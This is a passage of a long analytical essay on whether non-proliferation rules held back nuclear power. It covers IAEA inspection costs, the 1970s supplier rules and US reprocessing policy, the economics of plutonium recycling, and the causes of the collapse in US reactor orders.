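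The commercial objection looks weaker than the political one. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have centrifuge plants with secrets to protect, and all three accepted the protocol. Egypt's reason is political, since it refuses further obligations while Israel stays outside the treaty.

Countries that refuse the protocol can still buy reactors, although some suppliers now make accepting it a condition of sale. Argentina, Brazil, Belarus and Iran were all running power reactors at the end of 2023 without the protocol in force, and Egypt was building its first with Russian help.

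### About six cents per megawatt-hour

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification. That is 39% of the agency's operating budget, and the same amount as in 2025. Dividing it by world nuclear output in 2025, in megawatt-hours (MWh), gives:

€171.4 million ÷ 2,702 million MWh ≈ €0.063 per MWh

A large reactor produces about 8 million MWh a year, which would make its share about €500,000.

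Generating a megawatt-hour costs roughly €30 at an old reactor whose owner has paid off the construction debt, and often more than €100 at a new Western one. Inspection costs six cents per megawatt-hour, which is about 0.2% of €30 and 0.06% of €100.

Dividing by the whole world's output understates the cost, because most inspection takes place in non-nuclear-weapon states. If those states generate only a quarter of the world's nuclear electricity and the entire inspection budget goes on them, the cost rises to about 25 cents per MWh. The budget line also leaves out voluntary contributions from governments. But even the €759 million the IAEA hoped to spend in 2026 on all its work, including cancer care and farming, comes to 28 cents per MWh of world output, and none of these costs is large enough to have stopped a reactor.

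Inspections also cost operators money, but this is harder to estimate, and nobody seems to publish a reliable worldwide figure. Madden, who evaluates safeguards for the IAEA, writes in *Viewpoint* (2026) that planning for inspections when a plant is designed reduces the burden on operators and the risk of "costly retrofitting". Ten full-time staff, probably far more than a large reactor needs for this work, would add 19 cents per MWh if each cost €150,000 a year.

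A one-gigawatt reactor generates 24,000 MWh in a day, worth about €1.4 million at €60 per MWh, so a lost day of operation would cost nearly three times the reactor's yearly share of the IAEA's bill. The industrial countries were therefore sensible to care more about interference than about inspectors' salaries. But light-water reactors, the most common type, have to shut down every year or two to refuel, and inspectors do their main check then, while the reactor vessel is open. There doesn't seem to be any well-documented case of a power reactor losing substantial output because of a routine inspection.

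### Reactors, enrichment plants and Rokkasho

A light-water reactor is easy to inspect because its fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies that stay intact. Inspectors can count them, and between refuellings the closed vessel keeps the fuel out of reach. An enrichment plant handles uranium as a gas, and a reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid, so inspectors at both have to measure the material.

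The caps in INFCIRC/153 reflect this difference. Each reactor adds 50 inspector-days, or a sixth of an inspector-year, to the country's yearly maximum for routine inspection. A plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, adds 30 × √E days, with a minimum of 450. Other large plants add 100 + 0.4 × √E days.

E is the amount of material the plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater, weighted by how useful it would be for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. Enriched uranium counts as its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment, so a tonne at 4% counts as 1.6. Because of the square root, a plutonium plant four times as large gets only twice as many inspection days.

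An enrichment plant that produces 500 tonnes of 4.5% uranium a year, enough for about twenty large reactors, has an E of roughly 1,200, counting the leftover uranium. Its cap is therefore about 115 days, little more than the cap for two reactors. Inspectors watch such plants more closely than the formula suggests, because since 1983 they have also had short-notice access to the halls where the centrifuges run.

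The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan is a far bigger job to inspect. At its full design rate it would process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year and separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium. E is then about 8,000, and the cap is nearly 2,700 inspector-days, the same as for 54 reactors. Japan and the IAEA have equipped the plant with automatic monitors and an on-site laboratory so that inspectors can track the plutonium continuously.

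Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. Dividing the agency's current verification budget by that number gives a rough cost of €12,000 per day, including laboratories, equipment and office work in Vienna. At that rate, 2,700 days a year at Rokkasho would cost about €33 million. The plant could take the used fuel of about 40 large reactors, so inspecting it would add around 10 cents per MWh to the cost of their electricity. That is more than inspecting the reactors themselves would cost, but small compared with the cost of reprocessing. Japanese estimates put Rokkasho's lifetime cost above 15 trillion yen, and forty years of inspection at this rate would cost less than 2% of that.

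Inspection doesn't explain the plant's delays, either. Construction began in 1993, and the owner has since postponed completion more than 25 times, largely because of trouble turning liquid waste into glass and a long safety review after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

Inspections can still seriously disrupt plutonium plants. By 1994 about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a fuel factory at Tokai, also in Japan, where inspectors could not measure it accurately. Under pressure from the IAEA, the operator halted work to recover the material and replace equipment, at a cost of about $100 million. Industry had feared such delays in the 1960s, though this one affected a plutonium fuel plant rather than an ordinary power station.

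### Is inspection too thin?

Critics of the present system more often complain of too little inspection than too much. One reason is that plutonium can't be measured exactly. The IAEA's benchmark for a good reprocessing plant allows an uncertainty of about 1% in the plutonium balance. At Rokkasho's full rate that would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities, so yearly accounts alone could not rule out the loss of several bombs' worth. More frequent accounting, cameras and continuous monitors help detect such a loss.

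The IAEA also says that its funds have not kept pace with the number of plants under safeguards, which has risen in recent years. In the late 2010s it was responsible for about 213,000 significant quantities of nuclear material, and it describes today's total as a record in its current budget document. Its 14,000 field days in 2023, which include travel and rest, covered more than 1,300 sites, an average of about 11 days each.

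In the 1980s, the main Western contributors began to insist that budgets across the UN system grow no faster than inflation, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the IAEA. Later they stopped allowing even for inflation. The 2026 budget follows the stricter rule, so members rejected the 3.8% annual increase the agency had wanted to cover rising prices.

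Members have not fully paid even the frozen budget. The EU told the board that €124.2 million of members' regular dues was outstanding, equal to nearly three-quarters of a year's spending on verification. The United States and China, whose dues make up 45% of the regular budget, have been paying late. Doubling the verification budget would add another six cents per MWh to the price of nuclear electricity, which is a poor reason to keep the budget small.

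Some gaps in inspection come from the legal agreements. Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most inspections, and 21 still had the original, weakest version at the end of 2023. Saudi Arabia, which plans to build power reactors, gave up its protocol only at the end of 2024.

Inspectors in Iran lack access, a problem that more money would not solve. Iran's enrichment sites were bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's declared highly enriched uranium since. The agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the material at several sites, though its inspectors were still visiting the Russian-supplied power reactor at Bushehr.

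## 1974 to 1981: supplier rules and the American turn against plutonium

### India's test and the exporters' answer

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Mumbai that Canada had helped build in the 1950s. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for a reactor to run on natural uranium. India had separated the plutonium in its own reprocessing plant, using chemistry the United States had published years earlier.

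India claimed that its 1974 nuclear explosion was peaceful and therefore did not break its promise to use the CIRUS reactor only for peaceful purposes. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would not accept this interpretation. It suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the explosion, with lasting effects on India's power reactors.

India had never joined the treaty, so its nuclear test did not break it, but the older practice of taking a customer's word had failed. The test also worried exporters about other customers, because South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil were all looking for reprocessing plants. In 1976, President Ford's staff wrote that Congress, the press and the public had grown increasingly concerned about plutonium since the test (*Paper Prepared by the Domestic Council and National Security Council Staffs*, published by the State Department).

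The Zangger Committee's export list of September 1974 covered reactors and their main parts, heavy water, and plants for fuel-making, enrichment and reprocessing. The committee had settled most of the text by 1972, before India's 1974 nuclear test, so the list was not mainly a response to that test. The list put Article III of the treaty into practice, so its effects count as effects of the treaty.

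The Nuclear Suppliers Group was a response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Seven governments (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London in April 1975. France had refused to sign the treaty and stayed out of the Zangger Committee, so Washington needed another forum that would include it. The IAEA published the group's guidelines in February 1978. Buyers had to accept safeguards on whatever they imported, guard it against theft, ask before reselling it, and promise not to use it in any nuclear explosive, including one described as peaceful. Sellers agreed to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants.

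France and West Germany blocked stronger supplier guidelines, so the guidelines did not ban the sale of reprocessing plants or require a buyer to open all its nuclear activities to inspection. A government that wanted an ordinary power reactor could still buy one on much the same terms as before.

Exporters would probably have agreed on similar rules without the treaty. They were alarmed by the 1974 nuclear test in India, which had not signed the treaty. France, one of the most important members of the new Nuclear Suppliers Group, had not signed it either.

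### Ford, Carter and Reagan

In mid-1976 the American government was still planning to help companies reprocess fuel. Robert Seamans, who ran the federal energy research agency, recommended a programme to provide reprocessing in the United States. Two of President Ford's senior advisers urged him to start work on it immediately, according to a summary published by the State Department. By the end of October Ford had decided to postpone reprocessing.

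The election campaign was part of the reason. On 25 September Jimmy Carter promised to stop Barnwell, a large commercial reprocessing plant under construction in South Carolina, until it was needed and safe, and then to allow it only under multinational control. The nuclear engineer David Rossin wrote in an account published by PBS that the few people who noticed took this for campaign talk. But Ford had ordered his own policy review that summer, and a White House paper published by the State Department had called reprocessing "useful but not crucial" to nuclear power for the next 10 to 20 years.

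Five days before the election, Ford (1976) announced in his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as "a necessary and inevitable step". He delayed its commercial use at home and asked all nations to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment plants for at least three years. He also said countries should build more reactors even if plutonium recycling proved unacceptable, and he offered guaranteed fuel to customers who gave up making their own.

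Ford admitted that the United States could not do this alone, since it now supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports. His officials worried about how allies would react. One of them explains in the State Department's *Minutes of Secretary of State Kissinger's Staff Meeting* that the drafters had tried to avoid appearing to impose American principles unilaterally. They planned to approach France first, then West Germany.

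Carter won, and in April 1977 he deferred commercial reprocessing and recycling indefinitely. According to a British government file catalogued as *Pages 7-8 from FCO 66928* (2023), he also restructured the breeder programme, moved research money towards other kinds of fuel, and promised to increase American capacity to produce nuclear fuel.

Congress had already begun to act on foreign sales. The Symington Amendment of 1976 threatened sanctions over trade in uninspected enrichment or reprocessing technology, and the Glenn Amendment of 1977 extended the threat to reprocessing transfers even if they were inspected. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act followed in March 1978, with only three votes against it in both chambers combined. It required customers without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear material, not just imports. They also needed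 American consent before reprocessing American-supplied fuel.

Weiss, the Act's chief architect, says in *Reliable Energy Supply and Nonproliferation* (2009) that he meant it to reassure customers as well as restrain them. Its first part promised reliable fuel supplies, an idea borrowed from Ford. But Congress had also ordered the government to renegotiate its agreement with Euratom, under threat of a cutoff, and some observers concluded that American supply had become less reliable. The cutoff never happened, and when the old agreement expired, the United States gave Euratom general permission to reprocess.

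Ronald Reagan reversed much of this in 1981. In July he said the United States would not obstruct reprocessing or breeders in advanced countries that posed no proliferation risk, and in October he lifted the nearly five-year-old ban on commercial reprocessing at home.

### Barnwell and Clinch River

Barnwell was the largest American project that the policy stopped. Its owners had designed it to take 1,500 tonnes of used fuel a year, and by 1976 they had nearly finished the main building. In December 1977, at Carter's request, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended its review of plutonium fuel, so the plant could not get an operating licence.

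But Barnwell was in trouble before Ford spoke. The owners still had to add units to solidify the waste and to turn liquid plutonium into a form fit for transport. These would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the owners wanted federal help. Two earlier American plants had failed. One in New York State closed for expansion in 1972, and its owners gave up when regulators demanded earthquake upgrades. General Electric abandoned the other, in Illinois, without operating it.

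Nobody took up Reagan's invitation. Barnwell's owners closed it in 1983, before it had processed any used fuel. Investors had reason to fear that another president would change the policy back, so Ford and Carter still deserve some of the blame. Utilities had also lost interest, because uranium was getting cheaper and the government had promised, under a 1982 law, to take their used fuel for a fee of about $1 per MWh.

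The Clinch River breeder, a planned 350-megawatt demonstration reactor in Tennessee, is weaker evidence that non-proliferation rules slowed nuclear energy. Carter tried to cancel it in 1977. Congress kept paying for it, but his opposition delayed the project by several years, during which both its costs and the doubts about it grew. By the time workers began clearing the site in 1982, the estimated cost had risen from about $700 million to around $4 billion, while the utilities' contribution had stayed at roughly $250 million. Environmentalists and fiscal conservatives allied against the project, and the Senate ended its funding in October 1983 despite Reagan's support for it.

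The policy may also have hindered ordinary reactors by making it less clear what would happen to their waste. California had just barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of used fuel, and six more states had anti-nuclear measures on the ballot that November. Ford's staff told him that opponents of nuclear power were already using the uncertainty over reprocessing and waste. Reprocessing alone would not have met California's condition, because it leaves radioactive waste that also needs a repository. The larger fall in American reactor orders had begun in 1974, before either president acted.

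### Tokai, South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil

Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant was ready to start in 1977, but the fuel it would process came from the United States, so Japan needed Carter's consent. After months of argument, the two governments agreed in September that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes over two years. Japan put off building a plant to convert the plutonium for use in fuel. Tokai started up that month and had processed about 1,140 tonnes by 2007. American pressure delayed the plant by some months, but no Japanese power reactor closed as a result.

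South Korea had arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from France, and American officials believed that it wanted a bomb. A memorandum in the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* reports that officials agreed Seoul should be persuaded to abandon the purchase. Washington warned Seoul that American loans and reactor sales were at risk, and South Korea dropped the deal in early 1976. It then built more than two dozen power reactors, using fuel enriched abroad. This is good evidence that a country can expand nuclear power quickly without reprocessing.

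France agreed in 1976 to build a reprocessing plant for Pakistan under IAEA inspection, but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan had a single small power reactor and little use for separated plutonium in generating electricity, so the cancellation had little effect on its energy supply. It also didn't stop Pakistan from building a bomb. Weiss recounts that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for the European enrichment industry, stole centrifuge plans that Pakistan used to build an enrichment plant.

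The West German sale to Brazil was much larger. In June 1975 the two governments agreed on up to eight power reactors, together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil had first looked to American suppliers, but American enrichment plants had been fully booked since mid-1974, so the United States could not promise fuel. According to Weiss, Nixon had stopped new orders to try to force Congress to allow private enrichment. The United States therefore damaged its reputation as a supplier before it adopted the new non-proliferation policy, and for reasons unrelated to it.

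Carter pressed Bonn to cancel the sensitive parts of the sale. Bonn refused, though in 1977 it promised not to sell any more reprocessing plants. Even so, only one of the eight reactors, Angra 2, has ever supplied the grid, and not until 2000. Angra 3 remains unfinished. Brazil ran into a debt crisis and had more hydroelectric power than it needed. The enrichment method it had bought, which forced uranium gas through curved nozzles, used too much electricity to compete, and Brazil never built the reprocessing plant. American pressure can't explain why most of the reactors were never built, since West Germany was willing to deliver them.

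### What the international evaluation concluded

Carter wanted other governments to reconsider plutonium as well. In October 1977 he opened the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a technical study that dozens of countries carried out over more than two years. American officials hoped it would identify reactors and fuels less useful for making bombs.

The participants reported in February 1980 that they could not rank fuel cycles by proliferation risk in a way that would hold for every country and period. They found that technical changes could help but could not replace safeguards and agreements between governments. They expected recycling in ordinary reactors to make little economic difference. They considered breeders more attractive, at least for countries with large grids and little uranium.

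Carter's officials knew this was a setback for him. A memorandum from the time, *Carter. NLC-7-31-7-19-3* (2021), describes how the American representative departed from his approved speech by accepting the refusal to generalise about risks. At a press conference, another official avoided a question about the report's "pro-breeder bias".

The case for breeders rested on the evaluation's forecast of at least 850 gigawatts of nuclear capacity outside the communist countries by 2000, which would have put great pressure on uranium supplies. In 2000 the whole world had about 350 gigawatts, and prospectors had found more uranium than the planners of the 1970s thought existed.

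### The countries that carried on

If American policy killed plutonium fuel, the fuel should have done better in countries that did not follow the policy. France, Britain and the Soviet Union were nuclear-weapon states with their own technology, so no other country could forbid them to reprocess. Japan needed American consent to reprocess and received it.

France has gone furthest with recycling. It reprocesses more than 1,000 tonnes of used fuel a year at La Hague in Normandy, and fuel made with the recovered plutonium supplies 10% of its nuclear electricity, according to Joule Post's *Can Nuclear Waste Be Recycled* (2026). In 2024 the government decided to keep the plants running beyond 2040 and prepare replacements. Its breeder reactors did much worse. Superphénix, a full-sized 1,200-megawatt plant, connected to the grid in 1986 but suffered leaks, long shutdowns and court challenges.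 It produced less than a tenth of the electricity it could have. The government closed it permanently after the 1997 election, partly because of its cost and partly because the Greens had joined the governing coalition. In 2019 France shelved the design for a successor.

Britain ran a 250-megawatt breeder reactor in Scotland until 1994. The government had withdrawn its support because it expected no commercial need for breeders for decades. Britain's newer reprocessing plant, at Sellafield, closed in 2018 as foreign customers stopped signing contracts, and the older one closed in 2022. The country now has about 140 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium and no reactor that uses it. In January 2025 the government decided to convert the plutonium into a stable form and bury it as waste.

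Japan's Monju breeder reactor leaked sodium in December 1995, months after it first supplied electricity to the grid. It ran for about 250 days in total before the government abandoned it in 2016. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is decades late and still hasn't opened.

The Soviet Union had the most success with these reactors. Its 600-megawatt fast reactor at Beloyarsk in the Urals has run since 1980, and Russia added an 800-megawatt one there in 2015. Fast reactors don't slow down their neutrons, which makes breeding possible. The older plant has mostly used enriched uranium, but Russia has fully loaded the newer one with plutonium fuel since 2022. Russia is also building a lead-cooled fast reactor at Seversk, in Siberia. But the great majority of the reactors it builds at home and sells abroad are light-water reactors, and it has repeatedly postponed a larger commercial breeder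 to bring the cost down.

Recycling survived in countries whose governments were willing to pay for it, but breeders remain rare even there. The comparison isn't perfect, because these countries lost a large potential American market and some foreign customers. But American policy is hard to blame for Superphénix's leaks or for Britain's decision that it didn't need a breeder.

### When recycling pays

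The economic argument depends on the price of fresh uranium. A utility can store its used fuel and eventually bury it, or pay to have it reprocessed. Reprocessing yields plutonium and uranium that replace some fresh fuel, so it becomes more attractive as uranium gets more expensive. The break-even price is the uranium price at which the two options cost the same.

In *The Economics of Reprocessing vs. Direct Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Bunn, Fetter and colleagues (2003) calculated the uranium price at which recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would break even. They assumed that reprocessing costs $1,000 per kilogram of used fuel, and that making the plutonium into new fuel costs another $1,500 per kilogram. Used fuel is only about 1% plutonium, so it takes roughly seven used fuel assemblies to make one new plutonium assembly. A kilogram of new fuel therefore costs about $7,000 for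 reprocessing plus $1,500 for manufacture. Cheaper waste disposal and recovered uranium offset part of that, but recycling would not break even until uranium cost more than $360 per kilogram, about nine times its price at the time.

They also calculated the uranium price at which breeders would break even. It was about $340 per kilogram if a breeder cost $200 more per kilowatt to build than an ordinary reactor, and $140 if it cost no more.

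Traders quote uranium in dollars per pound of uranium oxide. The figures in World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* imply that a kilogram of uranium is contained in about 2.6 pounds of oxide. American consumer prices have also risen by roughly 80% since 2003. The break-even price for recycling in ordinary reactors is therefore:

$360 per kg ÷ 2.6 ≈ $138 per pound in 2003 money

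$138 × 1.8 ≈ $250 per pound in 2026 money

Uranium averaged $90.24 a pound in October 2026, a little over a third of that, according to FocusEconomics' *Uranium Prices*. The highest price on record, reached in 2007, is $148, a figure that Nuclear News' *Uranium prices rise in August. Could they top $100/lb next year?* (2025) takes from a market-data firm. The price peaked again in January 2024 at $106, the highest in 17 years, according to the US Geological Survey. The table converts these prices, and two older ones, into the units of the break-even calculation.

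| Date | Dollars per pound at the time | 2003 dollars per kilogram of uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | about 42 | about 330 |
| 2003 | about 15 | about 40 |
| 2007 peak | 148 | about 340 |
| January 2024 | 106 | about 165 |
| October 2026 | 90 | about 130 |
| Break-even, recycling in ordinary reactors | 138 (2003 money) | 360 |

Uranium has never been expensive enough to make recycling pay in ordinary reactors, on these assumptions. But it came close in 1977, the year of Carter's decision. Companies that wanted to reprocess then were not being foolish, and the claim that Carter only stopped something plainly uneconomic relies on hindsight. The price soon fell, to about $24 a pound by 1981 and below $10 in the early 1990s. A plant that opened in 1980 would have been selling plutonium into a collapsing market. (Some of that collapse came from cancelled reactors, so the price wasn't independent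 of the industry's other troubles.)

Breeders look better at today's uranium prices. Utilities were paying $96.50 a pound under new long-term contracts at the end of August 2026, according to figures quoted by Crux Investor, a mining investment site. In 2003 dollars that is about $140 per kilogram, almost exactly the break-even price for a breeder that costs no more to build than an ordinary reactor. Nobody has built one that cheaply. Superphénix cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as the ordinary French reactors of its day.

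Most utilities buy under older contracts, so these price rises affect them slowly. American reactor owners paid an average of only $58.46 a pound in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026).

The difference in the cost of electricity matters more here than the break-even price. Bunn and his colleagues estimated that with uranium at $40 per kilogram, recycling in ordinary reactors added $1.30 per MWh. If that extra cost falls steadily to zero as uranium rises to $360, it would be about $0.90 at the October 2026 uranium price, or $1.70 in today's money. That is many times the cost of IAEA inspection but only 2 or 3% of a typical wholesale electricity price. So whether or not the rules stopped Americans from recycling, they could not have changed the price of nuclear electricity enough to have much effect on the number of reactors.

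Bunn and colleagues cite two other studies that found reprocessing more expensive, though by different amounts. An official French study in 2000 found that France would have saved tens of billions of dollars, and cut its total generating costs by more than 5%, if it had never reprocessed. A 1994 study by the OECD's nuclear agency estimated that reprocessing raised fuel costs by only about 14%.

### Would costs have fallen?

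Supporters of plutonium fuel reply that these figures come from an industry that governments cut short. First plants are nearly always expensive. They argue that engineers would have learned to build both more cheaply if Barnwell had opened and Clinch River had led to a series of breeders. The best example for this view is a fast reactor that researchers at Argonne National Laboratory were developing with its own compact recycling plant, which never produced pure plutonium. Proliferation was one of the objections when Congress and the Clinton administration ended the programme in 1994, within a few years of a full demonstration.

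Nobody can rule this out for a design that was never finished, but experience with conventional reprocessing is discouraging. France has reprocessed fuel from light-water reactors since 1976 without making reprocessing cheaper than disposal. Japan's Rokkasho plant drew on French designs, and its estimated lifetime cost of 15 trillion yen, spread over 40 years at full output, comes to about 470,000 yen per kilogram of used fuel. That is roughly $3,000, or $1,700 in 2003 money, well above the $1,000 that Bunn and colleagues assumed. The United States had a similar experience with a South Carolina factory meant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Construction began in 2007 with an estimate of about $5 billion, and the government cancelled the project in 2018, when the estimate had passed $17 billion.

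Breeders are a harder case because Russian engineers did learn to keep sodium-cooled reactors running reliably, so a longer American programme might have solved some of the problems that shut down Superphénix and Monju. But as long as uranium was cheap, a breeder also had to be about as cheap to build as an ordinary reactor to compete, and Russian engineers have not clearly achieved that in four decades of nearly continuous work.

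The American government is now trying again to use plutonium as reactor fuel. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan for recycling used fuel and to make surplus plutonium available for reactors. By June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was in advanced negotiations with companies over that plutonium. In November it chose eight projects to share up to $50 million for research on fuel made from plutonium and similar elements, according to World Nuclear News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026).

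The department also wants states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include enrichment, reprocessing and waste disposal. Twenty-six states applied, and the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) names five finalists and predicts up to $50 billion in investment. In December the department picked Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting agreements for sites, as Patel (2026) reports in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*. American reactors discharge about 2,000 tonnes of used fuel a year, according to Joule Post, so a plant the size of La Hague, which can take 1,700 tonnes a year, would not stop the 95,000 tonnes already in storage from growing.

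## 1974 to 1990: why reactor orders collapsed

### Dating the fall

The collapse in orders for ordinary reactors hurt the nuclear industry far more in the 1970s than the end of American reprocessing did. American utilities ordered a record 42 reactors in 1973, then 28 in 1974 and only four in 1975. The yearly counts below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, which lists no new orders from 1979 to 2003.

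| Year | US orders | US cancellations | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | Arab oil embargo (October) |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | India's test (May), Zangger list (September) |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | Nuclear suppliers begin meeting (April) |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | Ford postpones reprocessing (October) |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | Carter defers it indefinitely (April) |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | Supplier guidelines (February), Non-Proliferation Act (March) |
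| 1979 | 0 | 6 | Three Mile Island accident (March) |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | |

Utilities eventually cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they ever ordered, 53 of them before 1979. Koomey and Hultman (2011) report in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

Orders are a better guide than construction starts to when buyers changed their minds, because construction begins a year or more after the customer decides to buy. World figures for construction starts give a later date for the downturn. *Nuclear Energy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2023) reports that they peaked at 44 in 1976 and never came close to that number again. That timing makes the new non-proliferation policies look much more like the cause, since building slowed just as Ford, Carter and the supplier countries tightened their rules, but some of the 1976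 starts came from decisions made during the boom.

Ford's and Carter's policies and the 1978 Act can't have caused the collapse in American orders, because the collapse came first, though they might have prevented a recovery. India's test took place in the year that orders began to fall, so the dates don't rule it out, but it is still an unlikely cause. A utility in Ohio that bought an American reactor for its own customers needed no export licence and faced no compulsory IAEA inspection. At most, the test gave the utility reason to doubt that the government would allow plutonium fuel. Such doubts can't explain why utilities were also postponing and cancelling coal plants in 1974 and 1975.

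### Slower demand and expensive money

From about 1960 until the early 1970s, American electricity use grew by around 7% a year, which doubles it every ten years. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3%. The IAEA's *United States of America*, a country profile, puts consumption at 1,392 terawatt-hours in 1970 and 2,094 in 1980. At 7% a year it would have reached about 2,740:

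1,392 × 1.07¹⁰ ≈ 2,740 terawatt-hours

The shortfall of about 645 terawatt-hours equals the yearly output of 130 one-gigawatt reactors running at 56% of capacity, the low rate at which American reactors ran in 1980. That is close to the number of cancelled reactors, but the match is partly coincidental, because utilities would have met much of the extra demand with coal.

Utilities had ordered plants for demand that never arrived. They normally aim to have 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour of the year. Koomey and Hultman calculate that this margin was 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and stayed between 30 and 41% until 1984. Utilities with that much spare capacity had little reason to order more reactors.

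Many utilities also had trouble paying for reactors. The interest rate that American banks charged their best customers reached 12% in mid-1974 and about 20% in 1980 and 1981. In April 1974 Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, skipped its dividend for the first time since the 1880s, and investors became wary of all utilities.

Interest matters more for a reactor than for most power plants, because the owner spends most of the money before selling any electricity. If the owner spreads construction spending evenly over six years and borrows at 8%, compound interest adds about 28% to the cost. Over ten years at 12%, it adds about 93%. The real burden rose by less, because some of the higher rate only compensated lenders for inflation. The peak in interest rates helps explain why utilities cancelled 42 reactors between 1980 and 1982, but it came too late to explain the collapse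 of 1975.

Cheap fossil fuel better explains why reactor orders didn't recover than why they collapsed. Oil, gas and coal prices had just jumped when orders fell, which should have helped nuclear power. But American utilities kept turning to coal. Coal-fired generation rose from roughly 850 terawatt-hours in 1973 to 1,600 in 1990, while nuclear generation rose from 84 to 577. Gas was a weaker competitor at first, partly because Congress restricted its use in new power plants from 1978 to 1987. Oil prices then fell steeply in 1986, and gas was cheap too.

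A separate 1978 law opened the market to independent power companies. These companies and other non-utility generators produced 71 terawatt-hours in 1979 and almost 400 in 1995. Few investors in the independent companies wanted to risk building a reactor, because they would have to bear any cost overruns themselves, whereas a traditional utility could usually pass much of the cost on to its customers.

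### Construction times, safety rules and accidents

The fastest American reactors begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build. Construction times lengthened for reactors begun in 1973 and 1974. Builders had rushed into much larger designs before learning from the smaller ones, and they sometimes started work with as little as 10% of the design complete. Utilities that no longer needed the electricity also deliberately slowed construction, so the delays were partly a result of weak demand.

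Safety rules were adding to costs well before the accident at Three Mile Island. Charles Komanoff, an energy economist, calculated that the real cost per kilowatt of American reactors more than doubled between those finished in 1971 and those finished in 1978. The cost of coal plants, which were also getting new pollution controls, rose by about two-thirds. Komanoff argued that regulators tightened safety standards to keep the total risk of an accident from growing with the number of reactors. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, which burned through control cables, gave them another reason to tighten the standards.

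On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation, but regulators ordered changes at plants across the country, and reactors under construction became slower and more expensive to finish. These delays and costs help explain why many people think the accident ended American reactor building.

The number of operable American reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered earlier. This increase is hard to reconcile with Poberejsky and Gex's (2024) argument that the Three Mile Island accident stopped the fleet from growing. New orders had already fallen to two in 1978, the year before the accident. A more defensible claim is that the accident kept utilities from ordering reactors again once demand recovered. That may be true, but utilities still had a large surplus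 of power plants in 1984, and lenders had watched several nuclear projects go badly wrong.

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, ten years after world construction starts peaked, badly damaged what remained of the industry, especially in Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy gave it up. The Soviet Union, which had been building faster than most countries, abandoned many planned and partly built reactors. These decisions help explain why so few reactors were started around 1990, and they were responses to the accident, not to the spread of weapons.

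In 1974 the IAEA predicted that the world would most likely have 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, about ten times what it actually had. The shortfall of 3,250 gigawatts should not be attributed to any particular cause. The forecasters expected electricity demand to keep soaring, and they evidently didn't expect the treaty, which had already been in force for four years, to be much of an obstacle.

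*Nuclear Energy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* counts at least 93 reactors worldwide that builders abandoned after starting construction, about one in eight of those started. It finds that poor economics was by far the most common reason, though others included accident fears in Germany and a referendum in Austria.

### What the cost studies found

Economics is too broad an explanation for the collapse in orders, because non-proliferation rules could in principle have helped make reactors uneconomic. Several researchers have broken down construction costs to see what raised them.

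*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that the cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time total American nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design didn't lower costs, and in three of the four most common designs the first plant was the cheapest.

They then compared 61 cost items for one standard Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the cost increase. According to the government database that supplied these figures, the causes were a growing number of safety rules, constant redesign, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

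The researchers modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in after an accident. They calculated its cost from the volume of each material, its price and the cost of the labour needed to install it. Between 1976 and 1987 the design stayed the same, but the amount of steel installed per hour of work fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%. Workers interviewed at the time described waiting for tools and materials, overcrowded work areas and clashes between crews.

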